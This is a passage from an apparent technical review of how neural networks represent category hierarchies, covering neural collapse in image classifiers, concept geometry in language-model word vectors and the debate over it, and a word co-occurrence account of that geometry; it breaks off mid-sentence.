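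The theory also bears on the claim that all systems reach the same hierarchy. Saxe and colleagues prove that two deep linear networks trained on the same data will have identical internal similarities between items, even if no individual neurons match, provided both end up with the smallest weights that solve the task. Networks that start from small random weights come close to meeting this condition. Two networks that start from large random weights can give the same outputs but have different internal similarities, so good performance alone does not guarantee a shared hierarchy.

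Starting weights matter in nonlinear networks as well. Simon and colleagues describe a "lazy" kind of training in which the hidden activations barely change, although the network's outputs change enough to fit the training examples. Very wide networks train this way under some scalings of the starting weights, and large outputs at the start make ordinary networks train more lazily too. A lazy network's hidden layer can't differentiate progressively, because it barely changes. Its activations might still form a tree if photographs that look alike produced similar activations before training, but learning would not have produced that tree.

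Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks, like deep linear networks, often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. They add that no unified theory yet covers networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights. Experiments are therefore still needed to determine the order of learning in real classifiers.

### Broad categories first in real classifiers

Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) tested that order on ImageNet in *Hypernym Bias*. A hypernym is a broader term, as "dog" is for "husky". They trained several networks on the 1,000 leaf labels and mapped each guess to one of three broad groups from WordNet, which contained 522 kinds of artefact, 398 kinds of animal and 80 other classes. A network that mistook a husky for a Persian cat would still be right about the group. For comparison, they assigned the 1,000 classes at random to three groups of the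 same sizes.

A ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on the WordNet groups after 6 passes through the photographs, and on the random groups after 64. Guessing among three groups is easier than guessing among a thousand classes, but this is true of both groupings, and the gap remained when the researchers corrected for guessing. By the end of training, the network put 97.7% of photographs in the right WordNet group and 87.6% in the right random group. HINT lacked this comparison, which is good evidence that a network trained only on leaf labels treats animals as more than an arbitrary set of classes.

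The result held for three other architectures, including a vision transformer. Malashin and colleagues also tested two rival explanations, that identifying broad groups needs only the early layers or only the coarse, blurry content of an image, and found support for neither. In their networks, later layers always identified the broad groups better than earlier ones did. Alsallakh and colleagues, however, found that early layers did almost as well as the output, possibly because the two studies used different networks and methods.

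If the broad distinctions come from the photographs, learning the leaf labels should add little to them. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026) compared small networks trained on the leaf labels "cat", "dog", "car" and "truck" with others trained directly on two broad labels, testing both on the broad task. Training on the leaf labels never helped when the task was to separate animals from vehicles, but it was consistently better when the grouping was arbitrary, with cats and trucks against dogs and cars.

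Pirovano and colleagues attribute the difference to the boundaries each task requires. Features such as paws or wheels are enough to separate animals from vehicles, so learning to tell cats from dogs is extra work with no benefit. The arbitrary grouping separates cats from dogs and cars from trucks, so the network has to learn those differences anyway. For groupings between these extremes, leaf labels helped when training photographs were scarce and stopped helping as the number of photographs grew. Leaf labels also helped larger networks more than smaller ones. These results come from networks much smaller than modern classifiers, and the researchers have no general measure of how much the boundaries of two tasks overlap. Still, the results fit the theory that natural groups are easy to learn because the inputs already separate them.

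### Neural collapse

The opposing result is about what happens much later in training. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers long after they had stopped making mistakes on their training photographs. Four things happened in the last layer before the output:

- All the photographs of a class moved towards a single point, the class mean.
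- The class means moved towards equal distances from their common centre and from one another.
- The weights that the output uses for each class lined up with that class's mean.
- The network's answer came to be simply the class with the nearest mean.

The second of these is the problem for taxonomies. The researchers first centre the class means by subtracting the average of all of them, so that they sum to zero. Suppose the *K* centred means all have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine, *c*. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, and since the sum is zero,

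c = −1/(K − 1)

The predicted cosine between any two centred class means is −1/3 for four classes and about −0.001 for ImageNet's 1,000. The means are equally spaced, so "dog" is as far from "cat" as from "rose". In a dendrogram of the classes, every join would be at the same height and the order of the joins would be arbitrary.

The four-item example reached the same arrangement when the items had only labels as properties, and the reason is similar. Theorists usually explain neural collapse with a simplified model that lets the last-layer activations of every photograph take any value. The best solution then depends only on the labels. Since the labels make every pair of classes equally different, the best solution does too. A sufficiently flexible network can come close to this solution by undoing the similarities among its inputs. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and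 Hu, 2023) points out that an earlier team found collapse even with randomly assigned labels, which suggests that collapse has little to do with what the photographs show.

Papyan and colleagues saw the same trend in three families of networks on seven datasets, so it isn't specific to one design. But in their experiments, every class had the same number of photographs, and the last layer had enough neurons to hold the arrangement. Training continued for 300 or 350 passes through the data, without the usual random alterations to the images. They measured distances only in the last layer and computed the class means from training photographs.

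The last condition matters a great deal. Papyan and colleagues say that a collapsed network is no more likely to confuse one pair of classes than another, but the classifiers that Alsallakh and colleagues examined clearly favoured some wrong answers over others. A fully collapsed network makes no mistakes on its training photographs, so it can make them only on new ones, and its regular geometry may not extend to those. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that it didn't for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In several settings, more collapse on the training photographs went with worse performance on test photographs. The matter isn't settled, because another team, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that collapse does carry over to test photographs and to new classes.

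### From a taxonomy to equal distances

The two theories are compatible if a network builds a taxonomy and later flattens it. Malashin and colleagues found signs of this. They compared the distances between classes inside a ResNet-50 with their distances in WordNet at intervals during training. The correlation rose rapidly over the first five passes through the data, peaked at about 0.6 in the upper layers midway through training, and then declined. They interpret collapse as the last stage of a single process in which the network splits the classes into smaller and smaller clusters, until each cluster contains one class and the relations between classes are lost.

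The evidence for this account depends on how distance is measured. Malashin and colleagues first used ordinary distances between activations, which did not show the classes separating as they expected. They then ran the activations through UMAP, an algorithm that rearranges points while trying to preserve their local neighbourhoods, and measured distances in its output. The rise and fall might partly reflect how UMAP treats tight clusters.

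### What survives the collapse

Yang and colleagues asked whether a network that appears to have collapsed loses the structure of its data. They merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five by pairing dissimilar ones, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels. By the usual measures, the network's representations collapsed into five equally spaced clusters.

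Within each cluster, however, the original classes were still separate. To measure this, the researchers reduced each cluster to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for mapping high-dimensional data, and had a clustering algorithm split it in two without seeing the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the ten resulting groups. It identified the original classes in test photographs with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels from the start. The researchers supplied the number of classes and matched the ten groups to the ten names in whichever way scored best, but neither step could have produced such high accuracy unless the network had kept the classes apart. The separation was still visible after 1,000 passes.

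This shows that distinctions within a label can survive training, but the question about hierarchies concerns relations between labels, such as whether "cat" stays closer to "dog" than to "truck". Another of the team's experiments comes closer to testing that. They randomly split each of CIFAR-10's classes in two, so that half the cats had one label and half had another, and the labels did not indicate that both halves were cats. Early in training, the activations formed ten clusters instead of twenty. The two halves of each class later moved apart, but at the end they were still closer to each other than to other classes. A grouping absent from the labels therefore survived training, although the case is extreme, since two random halves of the same class are as alike as any two classes could be.

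Yang and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100 and another on 20 random groups of its classes. The network trained on random groups kept the classes within each group well separated. The one trained on the official superclasses merged classes that people would call similar and kept others apart. It mixed bicycles with motorcycles, but separated them from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters, while the other invertebrates in their superclass were more distinct.

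Here the network had a level of grouping between the superclass and the class, which it can only have learned from the photographs. This part of the evidence is a set of t-SNE maps that the researchers judged by eye, and t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between clusters. But it should do so for the random groups and the official ones alike, so the contrast between them is more reliable than either map alone.

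The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, and it was stronger under some training settings than others. All of these networks were trained on the same photographs, so hierarchical data don't guarantee that a classifier's last layer will keep structure that is missing from its labels.

### How complete the collapse is

Ordinary training often stops well short of equal spacing. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the effective rank of the class means, the same measure of spread that HEX applied to photographs. The effective rank of 100 equally spaced class means is 99. A ResNet-18 trained in the standard way on CIFAR-100 reached 57.1 on its training photographs. On CIFAR-10 it reached 8.6 out of a possible 9.

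An effective rank of 57.1 means that some directions account for much more of the difference between classes than others, as they would in a taxonomy. It doesn't show that those directions correspond to categories such as "animal" or "vehicle", because any uneven arrangement lowers the rank. A rank near the maximum doesn't rule out a tree either. The property lists of the canary, salmon, oak and rose form a clear tree, and their effective rank is about 2.6 out of 3.

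Koromilas and colleagues think equal spacing is desirable, and they propose new training objectives to produce it. With two of these, the effective rank on CIFAR-100 rose to 99.0, the maximum. Accuracy on test photographs also rose, from 72.1% with standard training to 72.9% with one objective and 73.6% with the other. So two networks classified photographs from a dataset with an obvious hierarchy slightly better than usual, even though their class means had almost no hierarchy, at least for training photographs in the layer the researchers measured.

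That is awkward for conditional universality. Flattening the taxonomy in the last layer apparently need not hurt a classifier, but the even spacing itself does not explain the better accuracy. A rival method that fixes the output weights at equal spacing in advance reached 94.8 on the same measure with no gain in accuracy on CIFAR-100. When Koromilas and colleagues tested how well trained networks transferred to other image collections, that method averaged 54.6%, against 67.0% for standard training and 70.7% for the better of their own objectives.

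A defender of conditional universality could reply that the taxonomy is in an earlier layer. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) gives this some support. It cites work that found a weaker form of collapse in the intermediate layers, and reports that the correlations among a network's neurons, which differ from class to class, don't settle into equal spacing late in training. But the earlier layers in Malashin and colleagues' ResNet-50 matched WordNet less well than the later ones throughout training, so earlier layers show less of the taxonomy as well as less collapse.

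The other possible reply is that the taxonomy was present earlier in training, which the ImageNet results make plausible. But defenders of conditional universality would then have to specify in advance which layer should contain the taxonomy, at what stage of training, and for which photographs. Otherwise, a researcher could search every layer at every stage and would probably find something tree-like in almost any classifier.

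## Word vectors in language models, and the objection from invented categories

Neural collapse erases the taxonomy from a classifier's last layer because class labels make every pair of classes equally different. A language model instead learns from text, where "dog" and "cat" fit many of the same sentences and "dog" and "granite" fit few, so it should represent related words similarly right up to its output. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, predicted more specifically that a taxonomy should appear in the last layer as right angles between vectors. They found these right angles for hundreds of WordNet classes, but critics then found them for meaningless categories too.

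### Unembedding vectors and whitening

A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and Gemma-2B, the open model that Park and colleagues mainly studied, has about 256,000 of them. The model's layers turn the text into a single vector λ of 2,048 numbers. Each token *y* also has a vector of its own, γ(y), of the same length. These are the unembedding vectors, which the model learns during training and then uses for every text. The probability of a token is

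P(y) = exp(λ·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ·γ(y′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The log-odds of "dog" against "sparrow", meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, are therefore λ·(γ(dog) − γ(sparrow)).

The formula leaves the angles between these vectors undetermined. If someone stretched all the unembedding vectors along one direction and shrank λ by the same factor, every probability would stay the same, but the angles between words would change. Anyone who wants to know which vectors are perpendicular must first choose a scaling. Park and colleagues use whitening,

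g(y) = C^(−1/2) (γ(y) − μ)

where μ is the average unembedding vector and C is the covariance matrix, which records how the vocabulary spreads around that average. After whitening, the vocabulary has the same spread in every direction.

Suppose a vocabulary spreads ten times as widely along its first coordinate as along its second, and two of its words are at (10, 1) and (10, −1). They point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. Whitening divides the first coordinate by ten and moves them to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

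The argument for whitening comes from earlier work by Park, Choe and Veitch, who wanted a scaling that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as the sex of the person a word refers to and the language the word is in. Whitening is their estimate of that scaling. The results depend on it, because the right angles disappeared when Park and colleagues centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them.

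### Steering towards "animal"

The prediction comes from thinking about how one would steer a model. Adding a vector *v* to the whitened version of λ changes the log-odds of "dog" against "sparrow" by v·(g(dog) − g(sparrow)). Suppose *v* is supposed to make the model more likely to mention an animal. It should raise "dog" against "granite", but it shouldn't raise mammals against birds, or it would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". So

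v·(g(dog) − g(sparrow)) = 0

and the same holds for every other pair of animals. All animal words must have the same score on *v*, which makes a cat exactly as much an animal as a dog. All the other words must also share a score, and Park and colleagues choose the origin so that this score is zero.

This settles the direction of *v* but not its length. Park and colleagues set the length so that its square equals the score of the animal words. They call this vector the vector representation of "animal", written here as ℓ(animal). Dividing a word's score by the squared length should give 1 for an animal and 0 for anything else.

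Because the vectors have lengths, it makes sense to subtract them. The difference ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) separates mammals from other animals, and steering towards "animal" should leave that distinction alone. In the whitened space this means that the two vectors are perpendicular:

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

By similar reasoning, ℓ(animal) and ℓ(animal) − ℓ(plant) are both perpendicular to ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(bird). The vector for "mammal" is then the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part, and the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a different perpendicular part. The vector for "mammal" is not itself perpendicular to the vector for "animal", because it includes that vector as a component.

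The proof assumes that these vectors exist. Park and colleagues say they aren't trying to explain why they would, and they don't expect training to produce perfect vectors. Their definition of hierarchy is very permissive. One class is subordinate to another if its words are a subset of the other's, so a class made up of "dog", "sandwich" and "running" is subordinate to a class with those three words plus "France" and "diamond".

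### The WordNet tests

To test the prediction, Park and colleagues took every WordNet class with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which gave them 593 noun classes and 364 verb classes. They repeated the noun tests on a second model, LLaMA-3-8B, and got largely similar results.

For each class they fitted a vector to 70% of its words and held back the rest. If *m* is the average of the fitted words' whitened vectors and S⁺ is an approximate inverse of their covariance matrix, the class vector is

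ℓ = (d·m) d, where d = S⁺m / ‖S⁺m‖

This is a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding a direction on which the members of a class get high and similar scores. The formula guarantees that the fitted words' scores, divided by the squared length of ℓ, average exactly 1, so only words left out of the fit can test the theory. These held-out words scored close to 1 for most classes, and random words scored close to 0. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vocabulary, so that each word received another word's vector, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

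The held-out test is easier than it sounds, because Park and colleagues added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms to each class before splitting it. "Dog" and "dog" could be fitted while "dogs" was held out. Shuffling breaks the link between "dog" and "dogs" along with everything else, so it can't show how much of the success comes from near-duplicates.

Next, they tested steering by adding a vector of length 1 for "animal rather than plant". This raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. It changed the log-odds of reptiles against mammals by only −0.06. In two more trials, the intended changes in log-odds were 9.8 and 14.4, and the unintended changes were 0.4 and −0.2.

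The side effect on mammals and reptiles varied around its average, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 across pairs of words, so the odds for an individual pair often changed by a factor of three or more. Because the log-odds are linear in λ, the change is the same whatever text the model is reading. The trials therefore measure the word vectors again, using the same words that went into the fit, and do not test what the model writes.

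Finally, Park and colleagues measured the angle between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. The cosine was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, so the angle was nearly 90 degrees, as the theory predicts.

### Bleggs and rubes

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post for the blog track of the conference that published Park's paper, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that the results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They ran the original code on emotion words, sorted into groups such as joy and sadness, and on five nonsense categories, each containing around a hundred unrelated things. Both sets produced plots much like those for animals. The animal categories also produced similar plots when the critics replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, as in an untrained model.

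Two facts about high dimensions explain most of this. First, a hundred words are few compared with 2,048 dimensions, so there is nearly always a direction on which all hundred score the same, whatever they mean. Second, random vectors are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two of them averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, where *n* is the number of dimensions. For Gemma, the standard deviation is about 0.022, so a cosine "close to 0" is what one would expect from unrelated vectors.

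Whitening makes matters worse, since it pushes the word vectors apart as far as the number of dimensions allows. With at least as many dimensions as words, it could make them all exactly perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues illustrate what follows with a vocabulary of six tokens, *a* to *f*, whose vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. They declare *a*, *b* and *c* to be "bleggs" and *d*, *e* and *f* to be "rubes". Among the bleggs, *a* is a "lant", *b* a "nant" and *c* a "blip". Representing each category by the average of its members gives

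ℓ(blegg) = (a + b + c)/3, ℓ(rube) = (d + e + f)/3, ℓ(lant) = a, ℓ(nant) = b

The dot product of ℓ(blegg) with ℓ(lant) is 1/3, and the dot product of ℓ(blegg) with itself is 3/9, which is also 1/3. Hence

ℓ(blegg) · (ℓ(lant) − ℓ(blegg)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

and the made-up taxonomy has the same right angle as "animal" and "mammal". The other relations hold too. ℓ(blegg) is perpendicular to ℓ(lant) − ℓ(nant) because 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, and adding the rubes changes nothing because they are perpendicular to both. (The post adds up the members' vectors instead of averaging them. That breaks the first relation, which comes to 1 − 3 = −2, but averages repair it, and they also have the lengths that Park and colleagues require.)

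Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its whitened vectors can't all be perpendicular, and the relations hold only approximately for invented categories, with errors of around 1/√n. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which shares two authors with Park's paper, includes a simulation with a similar result. Given enough dimensions, a simple model learned nearly perpendicular vectors for its concepts whether or not the concepts depended on each other.

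The critics make a similar point about shapes. Park and colleagues represent a set of categories, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, as a solid whose corners are their four vectors. But any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and four random points in 2,048 dimensions practically never lie in one plane. The nonsense categories also formed tetrahedra.

### Park's reply

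Kiho Park, the paper's first author, had replied in the comments on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. He pointed out that the critics' emotion plot was meant to show that "sadness" was perpendicular to the difference between "sadness" and "joy", but they had never estimated a vector for "joy". When he estimated one from their word lists, the cosine between "sadness" and that difference was 0.68, far from the 0 of a right angle. The cosine between "sadness" and "joy" was 0.22, about ten times the chance level.

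That removes the emotion words as an example of spurious right angles, but the critics also objected that opposites such as joy and sadness should point in opposite directions. According to the critics, Park's team replied by email that some contexts should favour both kinds of word, so there is no reason to expect a negative cosine. The critics still worried about what this would mean for steering. However, the theory predicts a positive cosine for two kinds of emotion, because both vectors should contain the vector for "emotion".

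Park replied to the point about shapes that the theory requires more than a tetrahedron, because the words of each category should also cluster at its corners. He admitted that in practice they are somewhat scattered. A reader who repeated the exercise with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary found similar solids, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals. The size of the shape may therefore be informative, even though the shape alone is not.

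Park also agreed that the first version of the paper had too few baselines. The revised version includes several, and the dispute largely depends on what they rule out.

### What each control tests

One new baseline replaces each class's parent with a randomly chosen class. The cosine is then far from 0, and Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the right angles are not merely a by-product of high dimensions. It isn't strong evidence, because the same thing happens in the invented taxonomy of bleggs and rubes. If "rube" replaces "blegg" as the parent of "lant", the dot product of ℓ(rube) with ℓ(lant) − ℓ(rube) is −1/3, and dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives a cosine of −0.5. The cosine moves away from 0 because the wrong parent doesn't contain the child's words, which is true of nonsense categories too.

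The other baseline is the shuffled vocabulary. Shuffling leaves the classes with the same sizes and overlaps but removes their meaning. These are the results for Gemma's nouns:

| Measurement | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Score of held-out words on their class vector | near 1 | near 0 |
| Cosine of parent with child minus parent, fitted to all words | near 0 | near 0 |
| The same cosine, fitted to a separate 70% of words for each class | near 0 | about −0.2 |
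| Cosine between sibling classes, such as "mammal" and "bird" | well above 0 | near 0 |

The second row confirms the critics' main point that, when the fit includes every word, meaningless nested classes have the same right angles as real ones. Park and colleagues accept this and prove it for random vectors in an appendix.

They base their argument on the third row, where separate 70% samples mean that the child's fitted words are no longer a subset of the parent's. The size of the shuffled result is easy to reproduce with a parent of 300 words and a child containing 100 of them, all with perpendicular unit vectors. The samples contain 210 and 70 words and share about 49. Using averages as before, the dot product of the two class vectors is 49/(70 × 210), or 0.0033, while the parent's squared length is 1/210, or 0.0048. The two no longer cancel, and the cosine is −0.19.

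Real classes avoid this because their words have something in common. Any large sample of animal words gives nearly the same vector, so it hardly matters which words the parent and child samples share. The third row therefore tests much the same thing as the first, which is whether a class vector applies to words that did not go into it. "Animal" passes this test, unlike a nonsense category. The general argument about high dimensions doesn't explain this difference, so it is a real finding about language models, but it concerns single categories. Once a parent and its child both generalise, and the child's words are among the parent's, a cosine near 0 adds little further evidence.

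It does add the claim that mammals score no higher on "animal" than birds or insects do. The average across classes is a poor test of this. If the child classes divide up all of the parent's words and every class vector is a simple average, the children that score too high exactly offset those that score too low. Park and colleagues' fitted vectors are not simple averages, so the offset is only approximate for them, but the spread of the cosines around 0 is still more informative than their average.

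The fourth row is the best evidence of a taxonomy. "Mammal" and "bird" have few if any words in common, so the fitting procedure doesn't make their vectors similar, and the similarity vanishes after shuffling. In the real model, the cosines between classes follow the distances in WordNet. HINT's probes could not show this kind of organisation. It doesn't require machinery devoted to hierarchy, since *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reproduces the right angles from statistics about which words occur together.

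A comparison with arbitrary groups of real classes is still missing. Shuffling destroys both "mammal" and "animal", so it can't show whether the model has a category of animals in addition to its categories of mammals, birds and fish. Held-out words from an invented parent category that combines mammals, furniture and scientists might well score near 1 too, because a held-out mammal resembles the mammals used in the fit.

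### Middle layers and longer names

These results concern a fixed list of word vectors at the end of the model. Whitening works only there, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the inner layers as an open question. Their method also needs each concept to be a single token, which excludes names such as "Babe Ruth". *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) addresses both limitations.

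They studied four models with 3 to 14 billion weights, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen3 family. Their data cover locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. The locations form a part-whole hierarchy, in which Osaka is part of Japan, which is part of Eastern Asia. The other domains use "is a" relations, as in "Lionel Messi is a soccer player". For each model, they kept only the facts it got right in a multiple-choice quiz.

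Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, approximates part of the model's own computation. When Llama 3.1 8B completes "Osaka is part of", its activations for "Osaka" at layer 12 influence its activations for "Japan" at layer 21. Sakata and colleagues measure how much each number at the later layer would change if each number at the earlier layer changed slightly. Averaging over eight examples gives a matrix *W* and an offset *b*, and the approximation is

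parent ≈ W·child + b

They fit a separate map for each domain and each level of the tree. They then use an approximate inverse of the map *W* that keeps only its strongest directions. Applying this inverse to the activations for "Japan" gives a vector that should be typical of places in Japan. To classify a place, they choose the parent whose vector has the largest dot product with the place's activations.

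The vector for "Japan" comes from the activations for its name, not from a direction fitted to a list of Japanese cities, so an arbitrary list is much less likely to succeed merely because the space has many dimensions. The test is also stricter than one that splits the words at random. For locations, Sakata and colleagues fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

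They used two other methods for comparison. One averages the activations of a parent's known children. The other is a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, which had the advantage of seeing some of the test data. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the levels of each tree, were:

| | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
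| Accuracy, averaging | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy, support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy, Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Successful edits, Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last row shows whether the model uses the information. Sakata and colleagues subtracted the vector for the true parent from the child's activations, added the vector for a different parent, and counted the edit as a success if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. They could move Silvassa from India to Japan, but they couldn't change LeBron James from a basketball player to a tennis player. Edits worked less well on the largest model, Qwen3 14B. Only 12% succeeded for organisms, although the method identified the right parent about 80% of the time. In that model,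 the directions that reveal the parent seem to have little influence on the answer.

High accuracy doesn't show that models store hierarchies differently from other facts. Sakata and colleagues adapted their method from one that recovers ordinary facts, such as the instrument that Miles Davis played. A model could store "Osaka is in Japan" and "Japan is in Eastern Asia" as two separate facts, without any tree connecting them. The method tests each level separately, and its results are not always consistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, it placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but gave Eastern Asia as the next level up. It correctly classed dolphins as cetaceans but gave fish instead of mammals as the next level up.

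Sakata and colleagues do offer evidence about the arrangement as a whole. Accuracy and the success of edits both peaked when they kept 150 to 250 of the map's directions, whereas the models' activations have 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. Maps fitted on one domain could often be used to identify the right parents in another, but edits across domains mostly failed. They conclude that each domain has its own small subspace, and that the hierarchies inside these subspaces have similar shapes.

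The claim about shapes comes from topological data analysis. The procedure draws a growing ball around each concept vector and records the sizes at which clusters merge and loops appear or close. Comparing these records gives a distance between two sets of vectors, even if they have no items in common. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a baseline. The baselines included random vectors and nouns sampled from programming questions, business reviews, film reviews and a general collection of English text.

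This control changes how the vectors were processed as well as what they represent. The baseline nouns are activations taken straight from the model, whereas the concept vectors had been through the inverse map before Sakata and colleagues averaged them by parent and rescaled them to length 1. Five sets of vectors that went through the same processing might resemble one another whatever they represented. The ordinary nouns may also have a hierarchy, since a random sample of nouns from film reviews would include people, places and animals, all of which WordNet arranges in a tree. A better baseline would put an invented tree, or a set of unrelated facts, through the same steps.

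## Hierarchy explained by word co-occurrence

In Gemma-2B, the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" are similar, and across WordNet's noun classes, vectors tend to be more similar when the classes are closer in the taxonomy. This pattern could come from special machinery for hierarchies in the model, or simply from which words people use together. People who write about birds mention fish more often than granite, and a system that tracked only word co-occurrence would pick that up. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, turned the second explanation into a mathematical theory and tested it on simple word vectors and on Gemma.

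### Related words appear close together

The theory starts from a measurement. Nava and Wyart took the text of English Wikipedia, kept only the words that WordNet lists as nouns, and counted how often each pair appeared within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. Common words meet often whatever they mean, so the counts need a correction. If P(i) is word *i*'s share of the counts and P(i, j) is the share belonging to the pair, then

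R = P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j))

is how many times more often the two words meet than they would by chance. The normalised co-occurrence is

M = 2(R − 1) / (R + 1)

The co-occurrence measure is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they appear together three times as often. It always lies between −2 and 2.

They then compared M with *d*, the number of steps between two words in WordNet. A parent and its child are one step apart, and two children of the same parent are two steps apart. The average M fell roughly exponentially with distance:

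M ≈ 1.967·e^(−1.235d)

This gives 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for siblings and 0.014 for words four steps apart. Converted back to R, these values mean that a parent and child co-occur about 80% more often than chance, siblings about 18% more often, and words four steps apart about 1% more often.

M fell with distance even among pairs whose nearest shared ancestor was at the same depth in the tree, so the tendency of words a few steps apart to share a narrow category does not fully explain the decline. A more serious limitation is that the curve describes averages. Individual pairs scatter around it, and the main theorems do not account for that scatter.

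### From counts to word vectors

The next step concerns word2vec, a simple method that gives each word one vector. Training moves the vectors of words that occur together into line and pushes unrelated words apart. Earlier work, which the theory builds on, showed that this is approximately the same as choosing vectors whose dot products match M:

w(i)·w(j) ≈ M(i, j)

A perfect match usually isn't possible, because the vectors have far fewer coordinates than there are words. The best match keeps only the strongest patterns in M. These patterns are eigenvectors, sets of weights like those in the canary example, and each one's eigenvalue measures its strength. If the vectors have *K* coordinates, training keeps the *K* eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues. A word's coordinate for each eigenvector is the word's weight in that eigenvector multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue.

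Saxe and colleagues' deep linear networks also pick out the strongest patterns in a table of items and properties, but someone has to supply that table. Word2vec uses neighbouring words in place of the properties, so it needs only plain text.

### Why broad splits come first

Nava and Wyart prove two theorems about a perfect binary tree, in which every word above the bottom level has exactly two children. They assume that M depends only on distance, is positive and falls as distance grows.

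The first theorem is that the eigenvectors match the structure of the tree. Some give the same weight to every word on a level, so they reflect only how general a word is. Each of the others corresponds to one branching point. Its weights are positive on one side of the branch and negative on the other (or change sign from level to level, in the weaker versions), and zero for every word outside that branch. The reason is symmetry. "Flower" is as far from "bird" as it is from "fish", so when "bird" has a positive weight and "fish" an equal negative one, their effects on "flower" cancel.

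According to the second theorem, the leading eigenvalue for a broad split is at least as large as those for the finer splits below it. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a pattern in which every word has a positive weight.

A simplified example with only the four leaves of a tree shows the ordering. Suppose "bird" and "fish" are the children of "animal", and "flower" and "tree" are the children of "plant". Siblings are two steps apart and the other pairs are four steps apart, so the fitted curve gives:

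| | Bird | Fish | Flower | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Fish | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Flower | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |
| Tree | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.166 | 1.967 |

The eigenvector with equal weights for all four words has an eigenvalue of 1.967 + 0.166 + 0.014 + 0.014, or about 2.16. The one that separates animals from plants has 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014, about 2.11. The two that separate bird from fish and flower from tree each have 1.967 − 0.166, about 1.80. The broad split has a larger eigenvalue than the fine ones because "bird" and "fish" have weights of the same sign in it, so the 0.166 is added instead of subtracted.

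The theorems cover the whole tree, including the words "organism", "animal" and "plant". With all seven words, the same curve gives leading eigenvalues of about 3.47 for the common pattern, 2.71 for animals against plants, and 1.80 for each fine split. The gap between the broad and fine splits is wider because "animal" and "plant" now contribute to the broad split.

The ordering determines which distinctions a small model loses. If vectors for the four leaves have only two coordinates, "bird" and "fish" both get (0.74, 0.73), while "flower" and "tree" both get (0.74, −0.73). The second coordinate separates animals from plants, but more coordinates are needed to separate "bird" from "fish" or "flower" from "tree".

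### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

To see whether real vectors have these patterns, Nava and Wyart converted WordNet into a single tree by keeping one parent for each word. They removed words that were ambiguous within their vocabulary or that Gemma splits into several tokens. From the remaining 11,735 words, they sampled binary trees of 15 words, with three levels below the root. There were 21 possible roots, including "organism" and "cognition", with up to 5,000 trees for each.

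For each tree, they calculated the eigenvectors that the fitted curve predicts and compared them with the eigenvectors of the real dot products. Comparing them one by one would be unfair, because the two fine splits in the example have the same eigenvalue. Any mixture of them is an equally good eigenvector, so real data might produce "birds and flowers against fish and trees". The researchers therefore compared the spaces spanned by the *k* strongest eigenvectors on each side. If the predicted ones are u₁ to u_k and the real ones v₁ to v_k, each of length 1, the alignment is

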